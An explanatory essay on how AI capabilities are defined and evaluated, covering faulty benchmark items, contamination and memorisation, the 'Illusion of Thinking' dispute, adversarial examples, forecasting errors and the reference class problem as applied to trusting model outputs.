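The attempt clause excludes prompts that supply the answer. If success under one set of conditions were enough, such prompts would make almost any model capable of almost anything. Suppose the prompt includes the sentence "Each child gets 75,000". If the evaluator changes the size of the estate but leaves that sentence alone, a model that is copying will still answer 75,000. A prompt that contains the statute is different, because the model still has to work out the shares. Worked examples can also be legitimate. Harding and Sharadin see them partly as a way to get the model to attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it makes the attempt.

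### Does "some background conditions" make capabilities too cheap?

Users often can't choose the conditions under which a model answers. Someone who asks a company's chatbot about an inheritance can't change the chatbot's hidden instructions and may not know that including the relevant statute in the question would help. A capability that appears only under conditions the developer alone can create is of little use to this person.

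Other definitions are stricter. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world use, defines capabilities as what a model can reliably do "given specified inputs and conditions". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires a high average score over a range of tasks and prompts, and the score must stay high under small changes to both. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of tasks with one prompt and on 10% with each of nine others. It has the capability under Harding and Sharadin's definition, but its average over the ten prompts is only 18.5%.

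Harding and Sharadin answer this kind of worry by distinguishing general abilities from deployment-specific ones. To assess a deployment-specific ability, the evaluator chooses tasks in the proportions in which they will arise and holds fixed every condition that users can't control. Users of a web chatbot can usually vary only the prompt, and some customer-service systems limit even that to a fixed menu of questions. The test for attempts must also use only changes to the input that could occur in practice.

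With these restrictions, a model can have a specific ability without the general one. Kevin can't detect Ming forgeries in general, but he could do good work for an auctioneer who handles only vases Kevin has memorised. Similarly, a model that has memorised the answers to a set of questions can answer them in a deployment where no new questions come up.

This meets the objection, but it also means that a general capability may tell a user very little about a model's reliability. Even the deployment-specific version leaves something out, because it considers only attempts. For a user, the chance of a right answer is

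$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(\text{attempt})\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}) + \Pr(\text{no attempt})\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{no attempt}).$$

If a model refuses 40% of a domain's questions and gets 95% of the others right, the user gets a right answer 57% of the time. When the question is what a model will do in practice, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring and reporting how often it attempts the task.

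The permissive definition is more useful for comparing models. HELM, a large evaluation project, deliberately gave every model the same prompts. Harding and Sharadin object that a prompt can suit one model better than another, so a fair comparison of capabilities should test each model under the conditions where it does best. The same applies to comparing domains within one model, since a prompt that works well for contract law may work badly for inheritance. But for a company that will use one prompt for everything, the scores with that prompt matter more.

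### Test scores and inferred capabilities

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation, which reports how well a system did on a test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which infers the underlying properties of the system that explain its results. Burden says this view of capabilities broadly corresponds to Harding and Sharadin's.

A performance-oriented evaluation of a maze-solving system would report the share of mazes solved, while a capability-oriented one might report the largest maze the system could reliably solve. Suppose the system solves every maze up to 20 by 20 and none that are larger. It will score 80% on a test in which 80% of the mazes are that small and 50% on a test in which half are, but its limit is 20 by 20 on both. The limit is more informative, though finding it requires understanding what makes a maze difficult.

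A single difficulty limit can describe a model's capability only if the model fails more often as tasks get harder. Burden asks whether the chess computer Deep Blue would be "good at chess" if it could beat a world champion but lost to an amateur. The Go program KataGo raises a similar question because it has a real weakness against encirclement.

Burden also warns that a capability such as "navigational skill" is a hypothetical construct, something researchers use to explain results but can't observe directly. They can justifiably treat it as real if they agree on what it means and have evidence that their tests measure it. He gives particular weight to predictive validity, which is how well the construct predicts later scores. He also asks for external validity, which means that the test works outside the setting it was designed for. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test,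 at least partly because it can't read. For the invented legal model, "legal ability" inferred from the whole exam would be a very poor predictor of its answers about the one country's inheritance law.

### Replies and a rival account

Later writers have mostly adopted parts of Harding and Sharadin's account. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, adopt the separation between a model and its background conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites the account on the tendency to confuse competence with performance. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that evaluations should rest on an explicit theory of capability.

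The closest rival comes from Voudouris and colleagues, who cite Harding and Sharadin on the need to specify which system is under test but do not argue against their definition. They treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which depends on how much force it takes to break it. To measure a capability, they estimate

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta),$$

the probability of a correct answer $v$ given features $\pi$ of the task and its context and properties $\theta$ of the system. For arithmetic, the relevant features might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying the sum requires. The result is a curve that shows where the system begins to fail.

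They define a propensity as a disposition that varies with incentives. A model that never attempts a harmful task can therefore have a low propensity for it but a high capability, although evaluators may have to estimate the capability from safer tasks with a similar structure. This account also avoids the problem of discarded errors, since an evaluator doesn't have to decide what each output was directed at.

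It does require the evaluator to choose the relevant features in advance and measure them independently of the system's results. Voudouris and colleagues accept that no mature theory identifies those features for AI systems, and they see finding them as the main scientific task. In the inheritance example, an evaluator could vary the number of heirs and the length of the will and get a smooth curve for the exam as a whole, but would miss the problem without also varying the country.

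## When do failures and successes count as evidence about a capability?

A wrong answer is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if a model that had the capability would seldom have given that answer. Right answers work the same way, and count for little if a model without the capability would often have produced them too. People can read too much or too little into either kind of result, which makes four possible errors. Each can concern whether a capability exists or how far it extends, as in these examples about inheritance law:

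| Error | About whether the capability exists | About how far it extends |
|---|---|---|
| Over-attributing failure | "It misread this will, so it can't apply the law", when the question was ambiguous | "It gets one country's rules wrong, so it is bad at law" |
| Under-attributing failure | Blaming the prompt for a mistake that the model makes with every prompt | Treating a mistake as a one-off slip, when the model makes it for every will that leaves out the children |
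| Over-attributing success | Crediting legal skill to a model that has memorised the answers | Assuming that success on exam questions will carry over to real clients |
| Under-attributing success | Calling an answer memorised when the model worked it out | Crediting the model only with the exam's types of question, when it handles new types equally well |

Over-attributing failure and under-attributing success make a model look weaker than it is. The other two errors make it look stronger.

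### What one wrong answer shows

Suppose an evaluator is initially 70% confident that a model has some capability. A model without it would fail a given task 90% of the time. A model with it would still fail 20% of the time, because of unclear questions, awkward formats or plain slips. After one failure, the probability that the model has the capability is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.34.$$

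An evaluator who assumes that capable models fail only 5% of the time would get 11% from the same wrong answer.

More failures strengthen the evidence that a model lacks a capability only if they have separate causes. Three independent failures would reduce the probability that the model has the capability to 2.5%. But suppose a capable model fails only because of a single fault in the test, such as an answer format that the grader can't read. It would then fail all three tasks with probability 0.2, and the evaluator should put the probability that the model has the capability at 39%. This is slightly higher than after one failure, because a model without the capability had a fair chance of succeeding by luck at least once in three tries. The evaluator would learn much more by changing the format than by running the same test again.

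Faulty items can create a weak domain where none exists. If a model is right 90% of the time in every domain, but 40% of one domain's items have a wrong reference answer, its score there will be

$$(1 - 0.4) \times 0.9 = 54\%.$$

(With four answer options, a wrong answer would sometimes match the incorrect reference answer, which would raise this figure to about 55%.) Repeating the test won't expose the problem, because a model that knows the right answer will give it on every run and the grader will reject it each time, which looks exactly like systematic error by the model.

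### Faulty test items

Audits of benchmarks have found many faulty items, often concentrated in particular domains. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked the multiple-choice exam MMLU. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents an Arabic language model, also checks Arabic benchmarks. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) covers image recognition, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers repairs to real software.

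| Benchmark | What the auditors checked | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 5,700 questions | 6.5% (estimate for the whole exam) |
| MMLU, virology | Questions from that subject | 57% |
| Arabic benchmarks, 69,168 items in total | Items that at least one strong model got wrong | 5.3% of the total |
| MedAraBench, a medical set among these | The same | 18.2% of the set |
| ImageNet-Hard | A sample that a person relabelled | 41% |
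| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | The 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% |

If every fault in the virology questions caused the grader to reject correct answers, a model that answered 90% of them correctly would score 39%. Some faults are milder than that, but anyone who finds a model weak in medicine should check the reference answers first.

The high rates in the last two rows partly reflect selection. When builders or auditors pick out the items that models fail, they keep nearly all the faulty ones. Suppose that 5% of candidate items are faulty and that a model gets 90% of the sound ones right. Among the items it fails, the faulty share is

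$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 34\%.$$

Suppose 5% of a test's items have wrong answers in the key, and a model is marked wrong on all of them. If the model gets 99% of the sound items right, 84% of its recorded failures come from errors in the key. The stronger the models, the more a benchmark made of their failures measures mistakes in its answer key. This is a risk for any benchmark whose builders remove the questions that models already solve.

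SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a software problem and then runs hidden tests on its repair. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so they reject repairs that work. An audit found such narrow tests in 35.5% of the tasks it examined, and tests for features that the description left out in another 18.8%. In total, 59.4% of the audited tasks were flawed. These 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and progress had slowed, probably in large part because of flaws in the benchmark.

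OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it too. The Decoder reported that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement after finding faults in roughly 30% of the tasks. OpenAI puts the best pass rate at 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. Only about 70% of the tasks are free of faults, so the best model must have passed some faulty ones.

Correcting a test's faulty questions can raise scores considerably. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. They accepted 668 as released, repaired 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. These gains may be slightly too large, because the reviewers also used models'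 answers to find errors and suggest repairs, which could favour the answers models tend to give. The uncertain questions are not necessarily faulty. The team repaired questions only in mathematics, the natural sciences, biomedicine and computing, where experts can settle what is right.

Two benchmarks that agree about a weak domain may share mistakes. Errors in GSM8K (school maths problems) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) reappear in later benchmarks that reuse their questions, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026).

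### Failures with other causes

Even when test items are sound, a model's failure can be misleading. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model that fails a test of some competence must lack it. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can cause a competent model to fail.

Some tests demand a skill besides the one they are meant to measure. In Hu and Frank's grammar tests, for example, models did worse when they had to answer a question about the sentences. In another example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on deeper nesting.

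Other failures come from too little computation. The model Huginn-0125 can repeat its internal processing as often as the experimenter chooses. In one test sentence, someone putting glow sticks in jars has to buy larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model ranked "jars" above "glow sticks", but after more rounds it ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher.

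The last kind is interference between mechanisms. Small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, can learn a general method and still give wrong answers for a while, because answers they memorised earlier interfere with it.

The risk is that evaluators can call any cause of failure auxiliary and never accept that a model lacks a capability. Millière and Rathkopf's criterion is whether the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role when it succeeds. They think the most direct way to find out is to examine the model's internal mechanisms, but few evaluators can do that with a large commercial model. Lampinen's approach is easier to apply. If an evaluator thinks an extra demand caused the failure, the model should succeed without that demand. If it still fails, the demand doesn't explain the failure.

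### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, stop working when puzzles become complex enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles, with 25 attempts at each size. Two of the puzzles became the focus of the dispute:

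- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

Accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight or nine disks in the Tower of Hanoi and from three pairs onward in River Crossing. The models also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain complexity.

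Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the design of the experiments explained most of this. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the study counted those puzzles as failures. Lawsen also argued that full answers to the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles exceeded the token limit. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows at most 12 disks, while 15 disks would need about 330,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always succeeded, although Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics.

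Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they defend the rest. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the models typically made an illegal move after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before they ran out of room for their answers. Lawsen attributes these earlier failures to models cutting long answers short, but that doesn't explain an illegal move early in the list. Shojaee and colleagues also point out that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data. Writing one may therefore show only that a model has memorized it.

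A model's success rate can collapse sharply as puzzles grow even if its ability stays the same. A model that gets each move right with independent probability 0.99 would complete the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time ($0.99^{31}$) but the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time ($0.99^{255}$). But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. It would put the first mistake at about the same move with 10 disks as with 12, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12.

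Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no answer was long. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule. In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably solved solvable puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, the version in which the models Apple's team tested had collapsed at three pairs. It struggled most with puzzles that had four or five pairs and a three-person boat, which have very few solutions.

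In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had a model make each Tower of Hanoi move through an interface that showed the resulting position, but its performance still collapsed just as early.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They gave each move to a separate call to a fairly small model and repeated the call until one answer was $k$ votes ahead. If each call is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

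$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

At $p = 0.99$, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of getting every move right, and a lead of four gives 99%. The method works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step, so it wouldn't remove a systematic error. The researchers also divided the procedure into steps for the model. Still, a model that can't finish a long procedure in one answer may be able to do every step of it.

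The contrast has persisted in newer models. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two frontier models were tested without tools on 100 problems at the greatest depth, and one solved a single problem while the other solved none. A model that could write and run code solved 44 out of 50.

Shojaee and colleagues were right that the models they tested couldn't carry out hundreds of dependent steps in text, and making the answers shorter didn't fix that. But the impossible River Crossing puzzles are not evidence about the models, and Gemini's results on solvable ones are evidence against a general inability to plan under constraints. Four puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues call "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", are far too narrow a basis for a general verdict on reasoning.

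### Are adversarial images evidence of fake success?

A failure can also lead people to reinterpret a model's successes. Changes to a photograph too small for people to notice can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took such adversarial images as a sign that classifiers hadn't learned the real concepts behind their labels. They compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, which looks impressive only from the expected viewpoint.

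Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that images contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the right label, and that a small change to the image can reverse these patterns. To test this, they altered images so that a classifier mistook them for another class, then labelled them with that class. A typical image in this set would look like a dog to a person but be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these images still did well on unaltered photographs, so it must have learned something true about cats from the invisible patterns.

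Later work has narrowed this claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if these patterns were as useful as ordinary visual features, a model should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images exploit predictive patterns, while others exploit blind spots in one network.

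If Ilyas and colleagues are even partly right, a classifier's errors on altered images don't show that its success on ordinary ones was fake. Concluding that they do would be what Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. They think the important question is how general the method is. By that standard, a model that uses an unfamiliar algorithm is competent at addition if the algorithm works for any numbers, while one that relies on a giant table of memorised sums is not. They accept human abilities as a reasonable place to start an investigation, as long as a model doesn't have to resemble people to pass.

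The errors still matter for reliability, because a classifier that depends on invisible patterns is easy to attack and may fail where those patterns no longer correspond to the same labels.

### Successes that show too little

Contamination inflates scores in the same way that faulty items lower them. If a model has memorised 40% of a domain's items and gets half of the others right, it will score

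$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 70\%.$$

*BenchMarker* (2026) looked for such problems in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. It found 47% of the sampled questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, online. In SocialIQA, which is about everyday social situations, 23% of the questions contained shortcuts. Removing the contaminated questions and those with shortcuts didn't change how models ranked, whereas removing badly written ones did. The stable ranking is only partly reassuring, because if contamination raises every model's score by a similar amount, the ranking will stay the same while all the scores are too high.

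OpenAI has more direct evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Verified than the presence of questions online, which doesn't establish that a model has memorised the answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks for up to 15 turns each, and all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't clearly specify, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning the software release that introduced it. A faulty item can therefore help to expose memorisation, because hardly any model could pass it without already knowing the answer.

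New tests can reveal contamination in old ones. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that people did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, while models did worse. One possible reason is that the models had been trained on the 2024 problems.

Shortcuts also inflate scores, as when BERT relied on shared words to judge whether one sentence implies another. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen exposed this shortcut with pairs of sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning. BERT and similar models tended to answer that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor", although it doesn't.

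A related problem with today's programming benchmarks is that a repair can pass the tests without being right. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to SWE-bench and found that one in five repairs that had previously passed were wrong. In 46% of these, the basic logic was wrong but happened to work on the original tests. Another 29% fixed the main case but missed related parts of the program.

Evaluators often reword questions to check whether a model has merely memorised them, but the rewording can fail. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a program for restructuring sentences that left between 57% and 93% of the items unchanged, depending on the benchmark. A model that had memorised every answer would look robust on such a test.

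### Successes that people underrated

Clear cases of people wrongly dismissing a success are harder to find. Millière and Rathkopf describe one candidate, a dispute about analogies. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?". Lewis and Mitchell then reordered the alphabet, found that the models did much worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which those models did badly without a programming tool.

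Both sides may be partly right. If counting caused the drop, the new puzzles don't show that the earlier success was fake. But a person who understands the analogy can usually apply it to the new alphabet, so a model that can't has a narrower capability in practice, whatever the reason. Testing the same models with a reliable way to count would help show whether counting caused the drop.

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, cites growing evidence that language models can learn how phrases nest inside one another, even from about as much text as a child might encounter. He suggests it may therefore be premature to assume, as linguists often have, that models merely imitate how people use words and learn nothing about the underlying grammar.

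Forecasts provide broader evidence that people underrate AI systems. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

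| Question | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
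| AI solves an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

A forecast can be too low even when the forecaster has judged current models correctly. Some of the reasons Todd gives for his own misses are mistakes about trends. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. But he also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Here he under-attributed success, because he took good results on known problems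 as evidence of a narrower capability than the models turned out to have.

Not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI found that the median predictions in a survey about 2025 were mostly close, and almost exact for FrontierMath (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved). The exception was Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where the median was 20 points too low. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

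### Should people doubt successes more than failures?

Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers almost always use the distinction between competence and performance to question models' successes rather than their failures. They suspect that researchers do this because they reasonably want to avoid seeing human qualities in machines, but argue that introducing another bias does not correct the first.

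There is a good argument for doubting successes more than failures. Developers train models on text that may include the test, and they have commercial reasons to report high scores. Faulty items and poor prompts are also common, but developers have a strong incentive to find the ones that lower their own models' scores, while nobody has as strong an incentive to find the questions a model passed by luck.

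But this argument justifies doubt only where an easy route to the right answer exists. The chance that a model without the capability would succeed anyway varies enormously between tests. With the same 70% starting confidence, and a capable model that succeeds 80% of the time, one success has these effects:

| Kind of task | Chance that a model without the capability succeeds | Probability of the capability after one success |
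|---|---|---|
| New problem with a long, checkable answer | 1% | 99% |
| New question with four options | 25% | 88% |
| Question that is probably in the training data | 60% | 76% |

The probabilities in the middle column are invented for illustration, but their order is realistic. A proof of an open problem can't come from a leaked answer key, and a correct one is very unlikely to be luck, so it deserves less doubt than a score on an old public exam. A single success is stronger evidence that a model has a capability than that the capability is reliable, since a model that proves one theorem may fail at the next ten.

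### Which error costs more?

When someone is deciding whether to rely on a model, over-attributing success usually costs more than over-attributing failure. Suppose that relying on a model that lacks the capability would lose nine times as much as relying on a capable one would gain. The user should then rely on it only if the probability that it is capable exceeds

$$\frac{9}{9 + 1} = 90\%.$$

Discounting real failures is just as dangerous here, because it also makes a weak domain look safe. Wrongly distrusting a model matters more when the alternative is poor. Someone with no access to a lawyer may lose more by ignoring a good model than by occasionally following a bad answer.

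When the question is whether a model is dangerous, over-attributing failure and under-attributing success are the more harmful errors. Precautions are worth taking if the probability of a harmful capability exceeds their cost divided by the harm they would prevent. If they cost a fifth as much as that harm, the threshold is 20%. Suppose the capability in the earlier calculation is writing working malware, and the model has failed one test of it. An evaluator who allows for a 20% failure rate among capable models puts the probability that the model has the capability at 34% and takes precautions, while one who assumes a 5% failure rate puts it at 11% and doesn't. Neither would rely on the model for security work, so assuming too low a failure rate does no harm in that decision.

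The two decisions also require different evidence. A user with varied tasks needs to know how far a capability extends and how reliable it is. For a dangerous capability, knowing that it exists may be enough, because an attacker can try many prompts, add tools and discard the failures. OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. The software tests that rejected working repairs could therefore have made a model look safer than it was.

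## How broadly should a domain or a capability be drawn?

A nurse asks a model how much of a drug to give a four-kilogram infant. The question belongs to several classes at once, and the model's record differs from class to class (the numbers are invented):

| Class | Right answers | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 940 of 1,000 | 94% | 92% to 95% |
| Drug dosing | 106 of 120 | 88% | 81% to 93% |
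| Drug dosing for infants | 9 of 15 | 60% | 36% to 80% |
| This exact question | Not in the test | 0% or 100%, if the model always gives the same answer | None |

The narrower classes are more relevant to the nurse but contain less evidence. Fifteen items are too few even to establish whether the model is usually right about infant doses. In the last row, the model's accuracy depends only on whether this answer is right, which is what the nurse is trying to find out.

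The test results don't determine which row the nurse should use. Philosophers call one version of this difficulty the generality problem, and statisticians call another the reference class problem.

### The generality problem

Process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, object that the view is "radically incomplete" until it specifies which process has to be reliable. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and comes to believe there is a maple nearby. The events in Smith's eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and these events belong to countless types. For example, Smith is forming a belief by sight, identifying a tree by its leaves, and naming the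 species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. People are usually bad at the last of these, but Smith can see the tree because the obstruction is a window pane.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and rest on reliability rather than on some other standard presented as reliability. Choosing a type case by case fails the first condition. They compare it to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then deciding what is suitable after seeing the winner. Evaluators make the same mistake when they choose the domain after seeing which answers a model got wrong.

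Everyday types of belief-forming process are too broad. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Science supplies too many types, because boiling water at sea level is also boiling water and boiling a liquid, and all three descriptions are physically correct. The most specific type includes only cases with the same causes and the same resulting belief, so any belief in a necessary truth counts as perfectly reliable, even if it began as a guess. For a model, the type "answering 391 to 17 × 23" has a perfect record however the model arrives at the number.

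Conee and Feldman conclude that reliabilism's prospects for solving the problem are "worse than bleak". Bishop replies that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, which would make it a poor reason to reject reliabilism in particular.

### The reference class problem

The probability someone assigns to an event can depend on how they classify it. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that this is a problem for all the main interpretations of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency.

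Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a rodeo where only ten of the 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten former boy scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout there. The probability that he did not pay is 99% if one classes him as a spectator, 10% as a former scout and 33% as a Canadian.

Together, the counts show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make 11 people if the groups didn't overlap. But only ten people paid, so someone who paid must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. Overlapping classes can together provide information that none of them provides alone, although real data rarely allow such a definite conclusion.

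The choice of class can have serious consequences. In *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, Buchholz (2023) describes the case of Charles Shonubi, caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount. The trial court first multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, which treats Shonubi as a class of his own. After an appeals court rejected this for lack of "specific evidence", the estimate used data on 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. It could also have used all smugglers at that airport, or all Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, so he belonged to that class too.

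The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But two classes often overlap without either being narrower. If the model gets 19 of 20 questions about the nurse's drug right, Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine whether to use that record or its record on questions about infants.

An evaluator can also combine classes by pulling the estimate for a small class towards the record of a larger one. The model got 97 of the 105 other dosing questions right, or 92%. If that record counts as much as 20 infant questions would, the estimate for infants becomes

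$$\frac{9 + 20 \times 0.92}{15 + 20} \approx 78\%.$$

The number 20 reflects how similar the evaluator expects infant dosing to be to other dosing. The estimate is less affected by chance than the result of 9 out of 15, but it will be too high if infant dosing is a special case.

Both problems arise for AI because users have to decide how much to trust a new answer based on a record of past ones. According to *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), the probability of forming a true belief by trusting a model equals the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". Drawing the boundary of a domain means choosing that set.

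### Buijsman's case for judging reliability locally

The philosopher Buijsman, whom Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, quotes on this question, thinks that a user should count the model's successes and failures only on inputs similar to the actual one. His argument has three steps:

1. Over all possible inputs, nearly every machine-learning system is unreliable.
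2. People can still get justified beliefs from such systems.
3. So if justification depends on reliability, it must be reliability over a smaller range of inputs.

To support the first step, Buijsman cites a study by Alcorn and colleagues in which an image classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in typical positions but misidentified them in 97% of possible poses. It mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. To support the second, he points to systems that outperform people within a limited area. For example, a simple model can predict house prices better than people for the kinds of house in its training data, but worse than people for other kinds.

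Someone who accepts all this could still narrow the process instead of the range, defining it as "believing the classifier about upright vehicles" and counting every case of it. Buijsman replies that the user does the same thing in every case, which is to believe an output on the evidence that the system gave it. Theories that sort processes by a person's evidence or mental steps will therefore put all these cases into one type.

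A theory by Beebe does separate them, because it splits a type whenever some factor changes the chance of a true belief. But the splitting continues until each type contains only true beliefs or only false ones. Suppose someone "multiplies" positive whole numbers by adding them. This gives the right answer only for 2 × 2, and Beebe's theory would give that problem its own type with a perfect record.

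Buijsman's own proposal limits the range in two ways. First, the outputs must have similar content, so if a classifier reports a hammer, the range covers the images it labels as hammers and those it should have. Second, the inputs must be ones that small, plausible changes to the actual input would produce. The system's reliability within the range must also not be accidental, and training on similar cases is the usual reason to think it isn't. One system for classifying gender from photographs was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65% accurate for the group on which it did worst. Buijsman would say that it can justify a belief about a white man's face but not about a face from that group.

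He also considers judging a system under "normal circumstances", as Graham, another reliabilist, suggests. But all these faces are normal, and using the system on them is normal too, so this standard would hide the difference.

### Similar in what respect?

This proposal depends on what counts as similar. If the nurse's question said 40 kilograms instead of 4, its wording would barely change, but the patient would be a schoolchild rather than an infant. An evaluator who measures similarity by wording will include many questions about older patients and estimate accuracy at near 88%, while one who measures it by physiology will include only questions about infants and estimate it at about 60%.

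Buijsman's proposal resembles Timothy Williamson's "safety" condition, under which a person is safe from error only if they don't form a false belief of that kind in any close case. Baker-Hytch (2018), in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, quotes Williamson conceding that his account also faces the generality problem, because one has to ask how similar a case must be to count as close.

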